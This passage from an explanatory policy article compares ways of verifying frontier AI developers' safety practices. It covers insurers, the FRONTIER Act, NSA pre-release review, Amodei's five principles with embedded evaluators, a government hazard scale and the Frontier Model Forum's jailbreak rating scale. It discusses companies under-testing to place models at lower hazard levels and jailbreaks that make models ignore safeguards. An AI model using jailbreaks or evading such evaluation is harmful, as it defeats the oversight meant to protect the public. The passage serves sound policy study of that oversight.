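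Insurers might make better checkers, because they pay when something goes wrong. An insurer can inspect a developer, charge more for poor safeguards or refuse cover. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, prefers a legal mandate that leads to one specialized insurer, ideally owned by the AI developers it covers and focused on catastrophic risks. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut, but it may not be strict with developers that own it.

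### What current AI proposals would verify

An auditor can check whether a developer follows its framework or whether the framework is good enough. An audit that checks only whether the developer follows its framework can't correct a low baseline that the developer wrote for itself. Gallagher sees this weakness in the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire federally licensed verifiers. These verifiers would assess whether a developer's frameworks and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so they would need their own standard for what is acceptable. Developers would still hire their own verifiers, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment, but the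 bill would require an annual government report on whether the audit industry stays independent of the companies it audits, as the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes.

As introduced, the bill would also bar states from adding new duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed overriding only weaker state laws and keeping stricter ones, "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under the original version, states couldn't raise the federal standard if it turned out to be weak.

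Another bill, proposed by Representative Josh Gottheimer, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer thinks outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

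#### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November 2026 essay combines several kinds of verification. Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. The other principles are embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build its successors, and limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

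*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They could be the best defense against temporary cuts. If B reduced its testing for the measured month, an annual auditor might not know what was normal, but an evaluator who had been there all year would notice the drop. Six researchers from METR have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

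Mowshowitz supports these ideas but doubts they will have much effect. He expects that a company such as xAI or Meta could game a required risk report if it wanted to, and cites Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 as a warning. He also writes that the companies haven't given embedded evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Limited access would leave a developer some room to decide what the evaluators see.

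#### The regulatory capture objection

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes an industry shaping regulation to serve its own interests, often by making it too expensive for smaller rivals to compete.

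This worry is reasonable because, in the A, B and C example, the 80-point standard cost only A's rivals money. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and plans to test a 14-day version of the waiting period. A large company can also more easily afford to host evaluators.

Amodei's plan would keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules, and would leave states free to pass stricter ones. A company mainly seeking protection would probably ask for the opposite. The government could also use the plan's blocking power against Anthropic's own models. A rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposed it, so legislators should judge each duty by what it would prevent. They could reduce the risk of capture by exempting developers whose models aren't dangerous and by not letting Anthropic's current practice define the standard.

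Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would be an absolute requirement with no baseline to game, but developers would have a strong reason to argue that their models didn't meet the definition of "too powerful to control".

### A common hazard scale

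A verifier needs to know what level of safeguards is enough. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged the Senate to have the government set binding standards instead of leaving them to AI companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper circulated in November, describes how the government might do this.

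Under the paper's plan, the US standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The approach is based on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

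B's past practice wouldn't matter on such a scale. If its model were at a level that required a score of 70, B would have to reach 70 whether its recorded score was 50 or 40, and a careless competitor couldn't lower the requirement. A developer of weaker models would face a lower requirement, so the scale would be fairer to small companies than a single minimum for everyone.

Developers would instead have reason to get their models placed at a lower hazard level. Nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds, which inspectors can measure. But inspectors would have to infer a model's abilities from tests, and a developer that didn't try hard to bring out dangerous abilities would find fewer of them. The paper therefore proposes placing federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to models and facilities, as the United States does at large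 banks and nuclear plants. Working closely with a company also has risks, as the study of German banks and their supervisors suggests, so the government might need to rotate its examiners.

The plan gives the agencies six months to publish the levels. That looks very optimistic, because the Institute for Security and Technology expects the necessary testing methods to take years. The agencies could start from the thresholds Anterola and colleagues have already worked out for some of the same dangers, but the group acknowledges gaps in its evidence.

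The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating *jailbreaks*, techniques that get a model to ignore its safeguards, shows what could go wrong if the agencies used a moving baseline. A jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* points out that a zero in 2026 may therefore not mean the same as a zero in 2028. This is fine for engineers deciding which flaw to fix first, but in a legal hazard scale, the same dangerous ability could drop to a lower level once enough models had it. Officials would also need to update a government scale as AI changes, but they would have to make each change openly, whereas the Forum's baseline moves whenever someone releases a stronger model.
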